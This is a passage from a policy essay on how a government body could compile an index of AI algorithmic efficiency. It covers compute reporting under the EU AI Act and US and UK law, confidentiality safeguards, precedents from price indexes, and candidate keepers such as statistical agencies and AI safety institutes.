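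The index rates tasks on a scale that Epoch AI developed, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. It runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without a human. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas was fully autonomous.

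Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. At least 64% of the work was rated AL3, just below the level that counts towards the 26%. If slightly more generous ratings had moved a tenth of that work up one level, the 26% would have become about 32%. A small change in how strictly work is rated could not explain the whole rise from under 1%, but it could easily distort the trend over the next few months.

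METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that since October 2025 the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic had reported 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Leaving out those models is selective submission, even if Anthropic had an ordinary reason to describe only its public products.

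Anthropic's wording also mattered. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. A company that writes its own report can accurately describe 1.97 as either "less than two" or "about two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by July.

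Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. An efficiency index should not use such estimates.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His concern is reasonable, and it would apply equally to an index keeper that published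 developers' training methods.

The company invited METR in and, under the terms of that access, could make redactions. The FSA had legal powers over Barclays and could publish the traders' emails.

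## How could the keeper get developers' confidential training data?

METR saw Anthropic's internal figures because Anthropic gave it access. A keeper with the legal power to demand figures wouldn't need a developer's permission, but it would have to decide which figures to demand, and developers would want to know what else the government might do with them.

### What the keeper needs

Outsiders lack four kinds of data:

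- the operations used in each training run, split into pre-training and the later stages;
- the runs that failed;
- the amount and quality of the training data;
- developers' own comparisons of old and new methods, in which they train the same small model both ways and record how much compute each needs.

Only the operation counts are essential, because the keeper can combine them with benchmark scores to calculate how few operations developers now need to repeat an old result. The other data would mostly help the keeper check and explain its number. For example, comparisons of methods might show whether the three Meta model families behind Ho and colleagues' 6x figure are typical. The keeper could therefore start by asking for a few numbers per model, which is easier to defend than a request for training methods.

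Without those numbers, outsiders estimate. For an ordinary language model, a common approximation for pre-training is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the model. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). The developer of a closed model may disclose neither number, and an outsider who guesses half the true value for both will get a quarter of the true total.

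Estimating compute from chips and running time has a similar problem. If the true utilisation was 0.85, as in one stage of Thomson's training, an outsider who assumed 0.3 would underestimate the compute by a factor of 2.8. In the earlier example, where the model trained with the least compute used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that error would raise the index from 50 to about 140.

The later stages of training are even harder to estimate. When Erben and colleagues looked at developers of reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. The researchers based much of their advice on informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

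Developers' own figures would be better, but they aren't exact either. In guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) lets a developer use any method that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. If the 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP reported for the model trained with the least compute were off by up to 30%, the index could be anywhere from 38 to 71.

The guidelines also specify which compute to count. A developer that generates 100 private samples of synthetic data and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out compute used for exploratory research, failed experiments in generating data, and training a larger model from which it distilled a smaller one. To learn about failed runs, the keeper would need a separate law requiring developers to report them.

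The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, would leave out discarded versions too. Its *Issue Brief* allows approximations that change the total by less than 5%, but recommends that developers report only the best variant of each model in a period such as six months. An index that tracks the cheapest model needs the other variants, because the best one may have had the most extra training.

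### The EU can ask, for some purposes

The AI Act already requires developers to record most of this information. Annex XI requires them to document a model's training compute, training time, methods and main design choices, as well as how much data it used and where the data came from. According to IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form*, a copy of the form in the EU's code of practice, developers give the AI Office the information intended for it only when the office asks.

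Open models are exempt from this documentation unless they pose systemic risk. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use, but doesn't have to disclose its training compute. This is a serious gap because small open models can be among the most efficient.

*Article 91* of the Act lets the Commission request documentation and anything else it needs to assess whether the developer is complying, but calculating an index is a different purpose. The Commission may also request information that the scientific panel needs for its tasks, if the panel asks it to. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 68* lists advice on classifying models with systemic risk among those tasks.

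An index might count as part of the panel's advice on classifying models. But a developer could object that advising on models differs from publishing a regular statistic. The information must also be "necessary and proportionate" to the panel's task. The Commission would probably have a stronger case for a single study than for a permanent index, so legislators who want an index should write the power to request data for it into the law.

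The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself. *Article 92* allows this to assess compliance when documents are not enough, or to investigate the risks of a model already classed as posing systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the office can demand source code, weights and access to the computers that host the model, up to the level of access the developer's own employees have. The weights would show the number of parameters, but to work out how many operations the training took, the office would still need the token count or the logs of the training run.

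Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*Article 101*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a company for giving a misleading answer to an information request, or for refusing one, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Stan also notes that the rules apply to any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

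The Commission sent its first requests later that month. Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the developers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which may be when the news became public. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". For some other AI products, that term means a company need not reply, but Article 91 requires an answer for general-purpose models.

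One set of requests covered safety and security, and the other, to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and summaries of training data. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to these companies, but didn't name them. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents. None of these accounts mentions compute figures for measuring algorithmic progress.

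The Commission also has limited means of checking what it receives. In an open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. The Commission is preparing secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would help it measure capability, but the compute figures would still come from developers.

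The Commission must protect business secrets, so a developer's competitors would not see its figures. But the Commission can use the figures as evidence that the developer broke the law. A developer near the threshold would know this when it filled in the form.

### American and British powers

The closest American equivalent to the EU's power is section 705 of the Korean War-era Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand information from companies for national defence. The Commerce Department uses it for compulsory surveys of industries such as chip-making. Anyone who wilfully refuses can be imprisoned for up to a year or fined up to $10,000, a small sum for a large AI developer.

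In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed using the Defense Production Act to make companies report every quarter if they were training an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report. The department thought the rule would cover no more than 15 companies. It never issued a final rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025. The act doesn't depend on that order, so another president could try again, but Congress has to renew this part of the act periodically.

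The proposal would have been a poor source for an index anyway, because it covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An efficiency index needs data on models that reach the same ability with less computation. A survey for an index would need a much lower cut-off, perhaps a hundredth of the legal threshold, and would have to include many more companies.

US law requires businesses to answer the Census Bureau's economic census every five years. Under Title 13 of the US Code, the bureau may use their answers only for statistics and can't show a company's return to a regulator. Even the copy a company keeps in its own files is immune from legal process.

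The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and re-enacted in a 2018 law, similarly protects data that federal agencies collect in confidence for statistics. An employee who knowingly discloses the data can get up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. But CIPSEA doesn't require anyone to provide data. A keeper relying on it alone would have to persuade developers to volunteer, and those with the most to hide could decline.

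Britain can also compel companies to share data. The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the Office for National Statistics, require all but small businesses to hand over information they already hold if the authority needs it for official statistics. That information could include training logs. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence. But Google DeepMind is the only one of the largest developers based in Britain, and the authority would struggle to get records that American companies keep in the United States.

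| Law | Must developers answer? | Can the government use a figure against the developer that supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if they offer a model in the EU | Yes |
| Defense Production Act | Yes | Yes, for purposes under the act |
| Census law (Title 13) | Yes, if the survey is compulsory | No |
| CIPSEA | No | No, unless the developer consents |
| UK Digital Economy Act | Yes, except small businesses | Generally no, with exceptions such as criminal investigations |

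The census arrangement looks best for an index. Congress would probably have to create a compulsory survey of AI training, since no existing survey collects these figures. The new survey would still miss Chinese developers with no American business, so the keeper would have to estimate their compute from what they publish.

### Would a lower threshold be a statistical purpose?

CIPSEA defines a statistical purpose as describing, estimating or analysing the characteristics of groups without identifying their members. It rules out using identifiable data for any regulatory or other purpose that affects the rights, privileges or benefits of a particular respondent. An efficiency index would help decide who has legal duties, so a developer could argue that compiling it is not a statistical purpose.

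The consumer price index suggests that a regulator could use an AI efficiency index without this counting as regulatory use of developers' confidential data. The US government uses that price index to adjust Social Security payments and income tax brackets, which affects almost every household's finances. Nobody treats this as regulatory use of the prices that individual shops reported, because the government applies a published average to everybody. An AI regulator would likewise see only the published number, not the figures behind it.

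The comparison is weaker when the index depends on very few models. In the example where the index is 50, the model trained with the least compute used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing the original 10²⁶ threshold by 50 also gives 2 × 10²⁴, so the developer's figure has set the threshold at exactly the compute its own model used. If its next model uses slightly more, the developer's honest answer will have brought that model under the law, which is hard to distinguish from using the figure against the developer.

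The index would be legally safer if it averaged many models and any new threshold applied only to training runs that began after it was set. Even then, a legislature should state in law that setting a general threshold counts as a statistical use. Otherwise, the first developer covered by a lowered threshold would have good reason to ask a court whether it does.

Under CIPSEA, the keeper would have to keep this promise even if a return showed that a developer had trained a model well above the threshold and never notified the regulator. The regulator would therefore need its own reporting requirements and inspectors, and developers would have to report some figures twice. Someone who mainly wants enforcement may find this absurd, but developers would be less likely to report honest figures if the keeper could pass them on.

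### When four companies make up the statistic

Even if individual returns stay secret, readers may be able to work them out from the published total. Suppose four developers used 70, 26, 3 and 1 units of compute, and the keeper publishes only the total, 100. The second developer can subtract its own 26 and learn that the largest used at most 74, which is within 6% of the true figure, 70.

Statistical agencies use the p-percent rule to catch this. They take the total, subtract the two largest contributions, and call what is left the remainder. They withhold the total if

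remainder < p% × largest contribution

With p at 10, the limit here is 7 and the remainder is 4, so the keeper must withhold the total. If the four had used 60, 30, 6 and 4 units, the remainder would be 10 and the limit 6. The second developer could tell only that the largest used at most 70, about 17% more than it actually used, so the keeper could publish the total.

The calculation treats each developer as acting alone. In the 60, 30, 6 and 4 case, the second and third developers could combine their figures and estimate the largest to within 7%. Agencies also tend to keep their value of p secret, because a competitor who knows it can narrow down the answer. A keeper that wanted an open method would have to leave p out of what it published.

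An index can reveal more than a total does. If it follows the model trained with the least compute, anyone can divide 10²⁶ by the published index value of 50 to get that model's exact compute. Everyone in the industry would often know which model it was. The p-percent rule can't help, because the index contains only one developer's figure.

Averaging hides individual models better, but a new model can still give itself away. Suppose nine models at a capability level have an average compute of 10²⁵ FLOP, calculated on logarithms, so the published average is 25.00. A tenth model arrives and the average falls to 24.95. Anyone can calculate the newcomer's value:

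10 × 24.95 − 9 × 25.00 = 24.5

That is about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the keeper rounded both averages to one decimal place, the same calculation could give a result up to nine times too high or too low. The rounding would change the index by at most 12%, which is small compared with the range of published estimates of annual progress, from 3x to 60x.

### Who gets to see the records?

Confidentiality may persuade developers to answer, but the keeper still has to check what they send. One option is a secure room, like those where the Census Bureau and the Office for National Statistics let approved researchers work on confidential data. Developers would send records to the keeper, whose staff would analyse them on isolated machines. A second person would check every result before it left the room. The keeper could recalculate old index values whenever the method changed. But someone could steal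 the keeper's copy, and keeping the records in a secure room wouldn't show whether they were true.

With on-site computation, the keeper runs a program on the developer's computers and takes away only the result. However, the developer controls the data fed into the program. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes ways to check this. A data centre could keep a record of what its chips did, and a verifier could re-run some of the declared work in another data centre that both sides trust. Special hardware could also ensure that only code approved by both sides runs.

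Most of Scher and Thiergart's proposals need years of further research, and they doubt that today's chips could resist a determined state. A national regulator checking a company has an easier job. Inspectors can already count chips, and Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protections to work well.

Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work inside a developer. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised them desks, badges, company laptops, permissions close to those of internal risk staff, and the freedom to publish (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). OpenAI pledged to match this, according to ANI's "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development" (September 2026).

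Evaluators with that access could see failed runs and comparisons of methods, which no form would capture well. They could also ask an engineer why two logs don't match. But the promise is voluntary and concerns safety, so a developer could end the arrangement or keep evaluators away from training records. Their freedom to publish may also be narrower than it sounds, given how much evidence Anthropic removed from METR's review that autumn. And evaluators who work inside a company for years may come to share its views.

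The Commission's 2026 rules deal with part of that last problem for the experts it appoints. The Commission must consider any contracts the experts had with developers over at least the previous 12 months, and it can dismiss experts who lose their independence. It can also make a developer switch off logging that would track what the evaluators look at. A keeper could copy these rules.

For the index itself, a secure room for the compute totals plus surprise checks at developers' sites would probably be enough. The checks should include models that don't seem to matter. If a developer overstates the compute used to train an efficient model, that model drops out of the trend, and a keeper that checked only the trend-setting models would miss it. If one of 20 returns were false and the keeper checked five at random, it would have a 25% chance of finding the false one, so the penalty for a false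 return would have to be large.

### The trade-secret objection

Developers can reasonably object that even a single compute figure is valuable. Combined with a model's benchmark scores, it shows competitors how efficient the developer's methods are and roughly what the model cost. Comparisons of methods are even more sensitive because they show which ideas work, so a rival could save months by not testing the others. A leak could not be undone, and a database covering every large developer would be an obvious target for spies.

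Much of this objection is about data that the index doesn't strictly need. For the rest, the law already has ways to balance secrecy against oversight. In a 2024 case, Germany's Federal Supreme Court required that disclosing trade secrets in a competition investigation be "suitable, necessary, and appropriate" (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). A request for total operations would probably meet that standard, but a request for every failed experiment probably wouldn't unless the keeper could explain how it would change the index.

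EU procedure also lets some outsiders see companies' secrets. When the Commission moves to fine a developer, that developer's named outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file, including other companies' secrets, though its own employees can't. The Commission accepted the risk of a leak to ensure a fair hearing. The risk would be smaller if only the keeper's own sworn staff could read the data.

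Theft is harder to address, because criminal penalties don't deter foreign intelligence services. The keeper can reduce what there is to steal by storing only the totals and leaving the detailed logs with the developer, which would be legally required to preserve them for as long as the index is in use.

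## Could a national statistical agency keep the index?

Statistical agencies already have the strongest powers to collect companies' figures in confidence, which is a good reason for one of them to keep the index. They are also used to publishing numbers that governments dislike, and have rules meant to protect them when they do.

### The rules that protect statisticians

The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014) contains ten principles that the UN Statistical Commission first adopted in 1994. No court enforces them, but under them agencies should choose their methods on professional grounds alone and use companies' data only for statistics. Agencies may also object publicly when somebody misuses their figures, so an index keeper could complain if a regulator misapplied its index.

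American rules are more specific. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 1* (2014), 16 agencies and units decide for themselves what to collect, which methods to use, when to publish and whom to hire. Each must be clearly separate from its department's regulatory and law enforcement work. The office can also recognise new statistical units, so a unit that Congress created for the index could get the same protection.

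A 2018 law put the directive's four basic duties into statute: to be relevant and timely, accurate, objective, and trustworthy with confidential data. The Office of Management and Budget then added detailed rules, which statisticians call the Trust Regulation. They took effect on 10 December 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025). Under these rules, departments must let their statisticians control their own methods and resources, and department staff generally may not comment on figures before their release.

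In Britain, the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 created the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament rather than to a minister. The authority writes a code of practice, checks official statistics against it, and can publicly criticise ministers who misuse a figure. The act also makes it a crime to disclose confidential information about an identifiable person or company.

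Agencies in both countries announce their main release dates well in advance, so a minister who wanted to hold back an awkward number until after an election would have to miss an announced date. In 2017 Britain's Office for National Statistics stopped giving ministers its figures a day early, which removed a chance to pressure the people producing them.

### An index that already changes what people are owed

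Some official statistics already change legal entitlements without anyone making a decision in between. The US Social Security Administration, which pays public pensions, raises benefits once a year by a formula:

increase = (average CPI-W, July to September this year ÷ average CPI-W, July to September last year) − 1

The Bureau of Labor Statistics computes CPI-W, a consumer price index for households of wage earners and clerical workers. It released the September figures on 14 October 2026, and later that day the Social Security Administration announced a 3.6% cost-of-living increase for nearly 72 million people (Boston 25 News, *Social Security cost-of-living adjustment will rise 3.6% in 2027*, 2026).

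The bureau has no say over benefits, and the Social Security Administration has no say over the percentage. Congress chose the index and the months. Some groups want a different index, the CPI-E, because older people spend more on healthcare. CBS News' *Social Security sets its 2027 COLA increase at 3.6%* (2026) reports that they back two bills in Congress to make the change. Congress therefore handles the argument over which index to use, and the statisticians can stay out of it. An AI law could divide the work in the same way.

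### An honest index in a bad formula

Congress used to raise pensions by passing a new law each time. In 1972 it made the increases automatic, and the formula it chose contained what the Social Security Administration, in *Consultant Panel on Social Security (1976)*, later called a "double-indexing error". Roughly, a new pensioner's benefit was

first benefit = percentage × average past wage

The law raised the percentage in line with prices. But wages also tend to rise when prices do, so inflation could enter the calculation twice. Suppose a worker's average wage is $1,000 a month and the percentage is 40, which gives a benefit of $400. If prices and wages both double, the percentage becomes 80 and the average wage becomes $2,000, so the benefit quadruples to $1,600 while prices only double. The real formula used several percentages and averaged wages over many years, so the effect built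 up slowly. People who had already retired were unaffected, because their benefits rose only with prices.

The programme balanced on the government's 1972 assumptions of 2.75% annual inflation and 5% wage growth. But inflation was 6.2% in 1973 and nearly twice that in 1974. In January 1975 a panel led by William Hsiao reported that payroll tax rates would have to rise by 55% to pay for the promised benefits, according to Kelley and Humphreys's *Congressional Intent Concerning the 'Notch' Issue*. The panel blamed the formula for about half of the problem and a falling birth rate for most of the rest.

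Congress repaired the formula in December 1977. The new formula held the percentages constant, adjusted each worker's past wages for the growth in average wages, and adjusted for prices only after the worker became eligible for a pension. Snee and Ross, in *Social Security Amendments of 1977*, credit this change with removing more than half of the programme's long-range deficit. But many workers born in 1917 or soon after got less than people with similar earnings who were born slightly earlier and kept the old formula, and a federal commission was still looking into their complaint in the 1990s.

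The trouble came from the formula and the forecasts, and better price data would not have prevented it. An AI law could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose algorithms improve 3x a year and the index measures total progress since a base date, so its first three yearly values are 3, 9 and 27. The regulator should divide the *original* threshold by the latest value, which would lower a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years. If the law required dividing the *current* threshold by the latest value each year, the threshold would fall to 1.4 × 10²³, which is 27 times too low, even though every index value was right.

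Legislators could catch an error like that by testing the formula on a few made-up cases, including extreme ones such as 60x a year. Congress passed the 1972 formula within three days of a senator proposing it as an amendment to a debt-limit bill. Kelley and Humphreys note that this route bypassed the committees that would normally have examined the new economic assumptions.

### The computer price index

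The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates US gross domestic product (GDP), has measured a kind of technical progress since 1985. To work out how much equipment businesses bought, it divides their spending by a price index. Before then it had no usable index for computers, so for more than two decades, as the chapter *Computer Processors* points out, it assumed their price never changed. If a company replaced a computer with one that cost the same and ran ten times as fast, the official figures showed no increase in investment.

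In December 1985 the BEA introduced price indexes that it had developed with IBM, a leading computer maker. They covered processors, disk drives, printers, displays and tape drives, according to Wasshausen and Moulton, in *The Role of Hedonic Methods in Measuring Real GDP*. The method was hedonic regression, which fits an equation that explains a product's price by its features. A simple version for computers would be

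ln(price) = a + b × ln(speed) + c × ln(memory) + d × (later year)

"Later year" is 1 for computers sold in the second of two years and 0 for those sold in the first. The speed and memory terms account for what buyers pay for a better machine. The number d measures the remaining change in price, which is how much cheaper a computer of the same quality has become. If d is −0.27, the price fell by about 24%.

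Statisticians can also limit the equation to cases where a new model replaces an old one. Wasshausen and Moulton imagine a $1,000 laptop replaced by a $1,200 one that runs 100 megahertz faster. If each extra megahertz is worth $3.50 in the regression, the added speed is worth $350, and the comparable price of the new laptop is $850. The quality-adjusted price has fallen by 15%, although a shopper would pay 20% more.

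An efficiency index could use almost the same equation, with training compute in place of price and benchmark results in place of features:

ln(compute) = a + b × capability + d × (later year)

index = e^(−d)

If d comes to −2.2 over two years, the index is about 9, or 3x a year. Ho and colleagues used a similar relationship with capability on the left-hand side. The choice of left-hand variable matters because an ordinary regression attributes all the error to that variable. With noisy data the two versions give different rates of progress, so a keeper would have to choose one and explain why.

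### The dispute over computer prices

The BEA's computer index fell by an average of 16.9% a year between 1959 and 2005, or about 5,000-fold in total. When the American economy grew unusually fast in the late 1990s, some commentators suspected that part of the growth was a statistical artifact. The suspicion was understandable, because from 1995 to 1999 the average price of a personal computer fell by about 8% a year, while the BEA's quality-adjusted price fell by 33% a year.

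Landefeld and Grimm (2000), in *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP*, calculated that adjusting personal computers for quality added at most a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth. Growth had risen 1.4 points above its 1973 to 1995 rate, so the adjustment could not explain most of the increase. They were defending the BEA's own method, but they also cited other researchers who had followed the prices of unchanged models from quarter to quarter. By that traditional method, desktop computer prices fell 30.6% a year, compared with 31.0% using a regression.

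Feenstra and Knittel later argued that the usual regressions may overstate the fall in computer prices, because a computer lasts for years while the software it runs keeps changing. An AI index has a related problem, since a benchmark may measure abilities that matter less to users or regulators a few years later.

The New York Fed slide deck *Hedonics and the National Accounts* lists three things that make such an index credible: stable results, agreement with other measures, and a consensus among professionals. Computer price indexes did reasonably well on all three. An efficiency index would do badly today, because estimates of progress vary widely and researchers don't agree on what to measure.

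Even so, the computer index is the closest precedent for an official measure of algorithmic progress. Government statisticians measured how quickly the cost of constant quality fell, and kept doing so for decades in one of the most widely used statistics in the world. Their task was easier in some ways, because anyone could look up a computer's price and speed, and no company became subject to a law when the index changed. The computer index also changed more slowly. At 6x a year, an efficiency index would match its 46-year fall in less than five years.

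### Staff, speed and money

Statistical agencies employ economists and survey specialists, few of whom know how to judge whether a benchmark is a good test of a language model. An agency could pay outside specialists to test AI models, just as the BEA hired a contractor in 2005 to develop a price index for custom software using proprietary data on thousands of projects. But the choice of benchmarks could affect the index more than any sampling error, and someone inside the agency would have to understand that choice well enough to overrule the contractor. AI developers pay people with that knowledge far more than a government can.

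The computer index also took a long time to arrive. In a 1961 report for a committee reviewing federal price statistics, the economist Zvi Griliches showed how regression could adjust for changes in quality. The BEA adopted the method for computers 24 years later. When it introduced a photocopier index in 2003, it used a separate regression for every two years of data. That pace is sensible for photocopiers, but if AI algorithms improve 6x a year, a threshold updated every two years would be 36 times too high just before each update.

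Funding is a more immediate problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has vacancies and its price survey has shrunk, so it would be right to repair its existing work before taking on AI. Congress would therefore have to fund the index separately. The Trust Regulation requires each department's inspector general to check whether the department's statisticians have enough resources, but the first review will come no earlier than 10 December 2026.

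### Would the agencies want the job?

A national statistical agency probably could not keep the index. If it became known for tightening AI rules, companies could lose some trust in its other surveys. Response rates to federal surveys are already falling.

Social Security weakens this objection, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics has produced the consumer price index used to set benefit increases for half a century without becoming a pensions regulator. But that index has many other uses, and the bureau would publish it whatever Congress did about pensions. If an efficiency index were used only for regulation, its keeper would look much more like part of the regulator.

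The BEA might have its own reason to do some of the work. Businesses now spend heavily on AI services, and to measure that spending properly the bureau needs a price index that adjusts for improvements in the models. That index would track the price users pay rather than training compute, but it would require the same capability scores. If the BEA published an efficiency index alongside it, as one of several AI statistics, the link to regulation would be less conspicuous.

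The BEA and the Census Bureau both belong to the Commerce Department, which restricts exports of AI chips and proposed the 2024 reporting rule for AI developers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics belongs to the Labor Department, which has no comparable role. If the bureau kept the index, developers would have less reason to fear that their figures would reach regulators in the same department, but it is short of staff and would have to build up the necessary skills.

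### How an agency does on the four tests

A statistical agency would be more independent of developers than most other candidates because it is publicly funded and has no developers on its board. But the BEA needed IBM's help to build its computer price index, and its first index for personal computers, in 1987, tracked IBM's own machines, with the bureau adjusting for quality by judgment (*BEA Deflators for Information & Communications Tech. Goods & Services*). Later studies found similar price falls, so IBM's involvement apparently did no great harm. IBM, however, had no legal duties that depended on the result. An agency that borrowed engineers from a large AI developer would fail the test of independence.

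Access to data depends on the legislature. With a compulsory survey under census law, an American agency would get better figures than any outsider has. Checking them would be harder. Statisticians are good at finding mistakes, such as a return with too many zeros, and they can compare one year's answer with the last. They have much less practice with a respondent who has a strong reason to lie and a technical team to help. The agency would need its own inspectors, or inspectors borrowed from a body that doesn't enforce the AI law.

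Statistical agencies do well on openness because it is already part of their routine. Under the Office of Management and Budget's 2014 directive, they should describe possible sources of error where appropriate and report mistakes they discover after publication. Outsiders couldn't reproduce an index that used confidential returns, but approved researchers could check the calculation in a secure room.

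The American arrangement is weakest against political pressure. The Trust Regulation governs how a department treats its statisticians, but it doesn't stop a president from removing one. It was already in force when President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025. The Office of Management and Budget, which wrote the regulation, is part of the president's executive office and could propose to rewrite it, though the four duties would remain in statute. The inspectors general who are supposed to check compliance also serve under the president, who dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. An index that lowered the threshold for politically connected companies would need stronger protection, such as a law that let a president remove the agency's head only for misconduct, but the courts might not uphold such a law.

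Britain's arrangement is better in this respect, because a minister who disliked a figure would have to deal with an authority that answers to Parliament. But the authority would still have trouble getting American developers' records.

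## Could a government AI safety institute keep it?

AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, already employ people who can judge whether a test of an AI model is any good, while statistical agencies employ few. Britain and the United States each set up an institute in 2023, and both governments dropped the word "safety" from the names in 2025. The EU's nearest equivalent, the AI Office, also regulates AI.

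### The British institute

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the UK's science department. No act of Parliament sets its mandate, so ministers can change it without a vote. In February 2025 they renamed the institute and told it to focus on security risks, not bias or free speech.

Britain's institute is well funded by the standards of such bodies. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's 2025 grant at £240 million and its annual budget at about £66 million. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research into more than 30 advanced systems.

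Developers voluntarily let the institute test their models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, the second model it had held back within a month, according to Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

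The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". Those are the right models for a safety institute, but an efficiency index also needs later models that match an earlier model's ability with less compute. The institute would have to test many small models that it currently has little reason to look at.

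Missing models would also bias the index downward. If the index follows the model trained with the least compute at each level, leaving out one of those models makes the index too low and the threshold too high, while leaving out any other model changes nothing.

### The American centre

The Biden administration's Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. In May 2024 the department gave it the goals of advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good safety practice and supporting cooperation on safety.

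In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the Commerce Department's announcement. By October 2026, after Trump had started calling AI "super intelligence", the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

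According to its mandate on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assesses foreign models. It must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". If the EU wanted an efficiency index to regulate more models, many of them American, the centre could hardly compile it without working against this mandate.

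Congress gave the centre $10 million of the $55 million it set aside for NIST's AI research, according to a letter from House members that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would employ 40 specialists for a year and leave nothing for computing. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has sponsored a bill to write the centre into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

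OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since the Biden years, and it later announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the centre had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives. So a change of government altered the centre's terms of access as well as its name.

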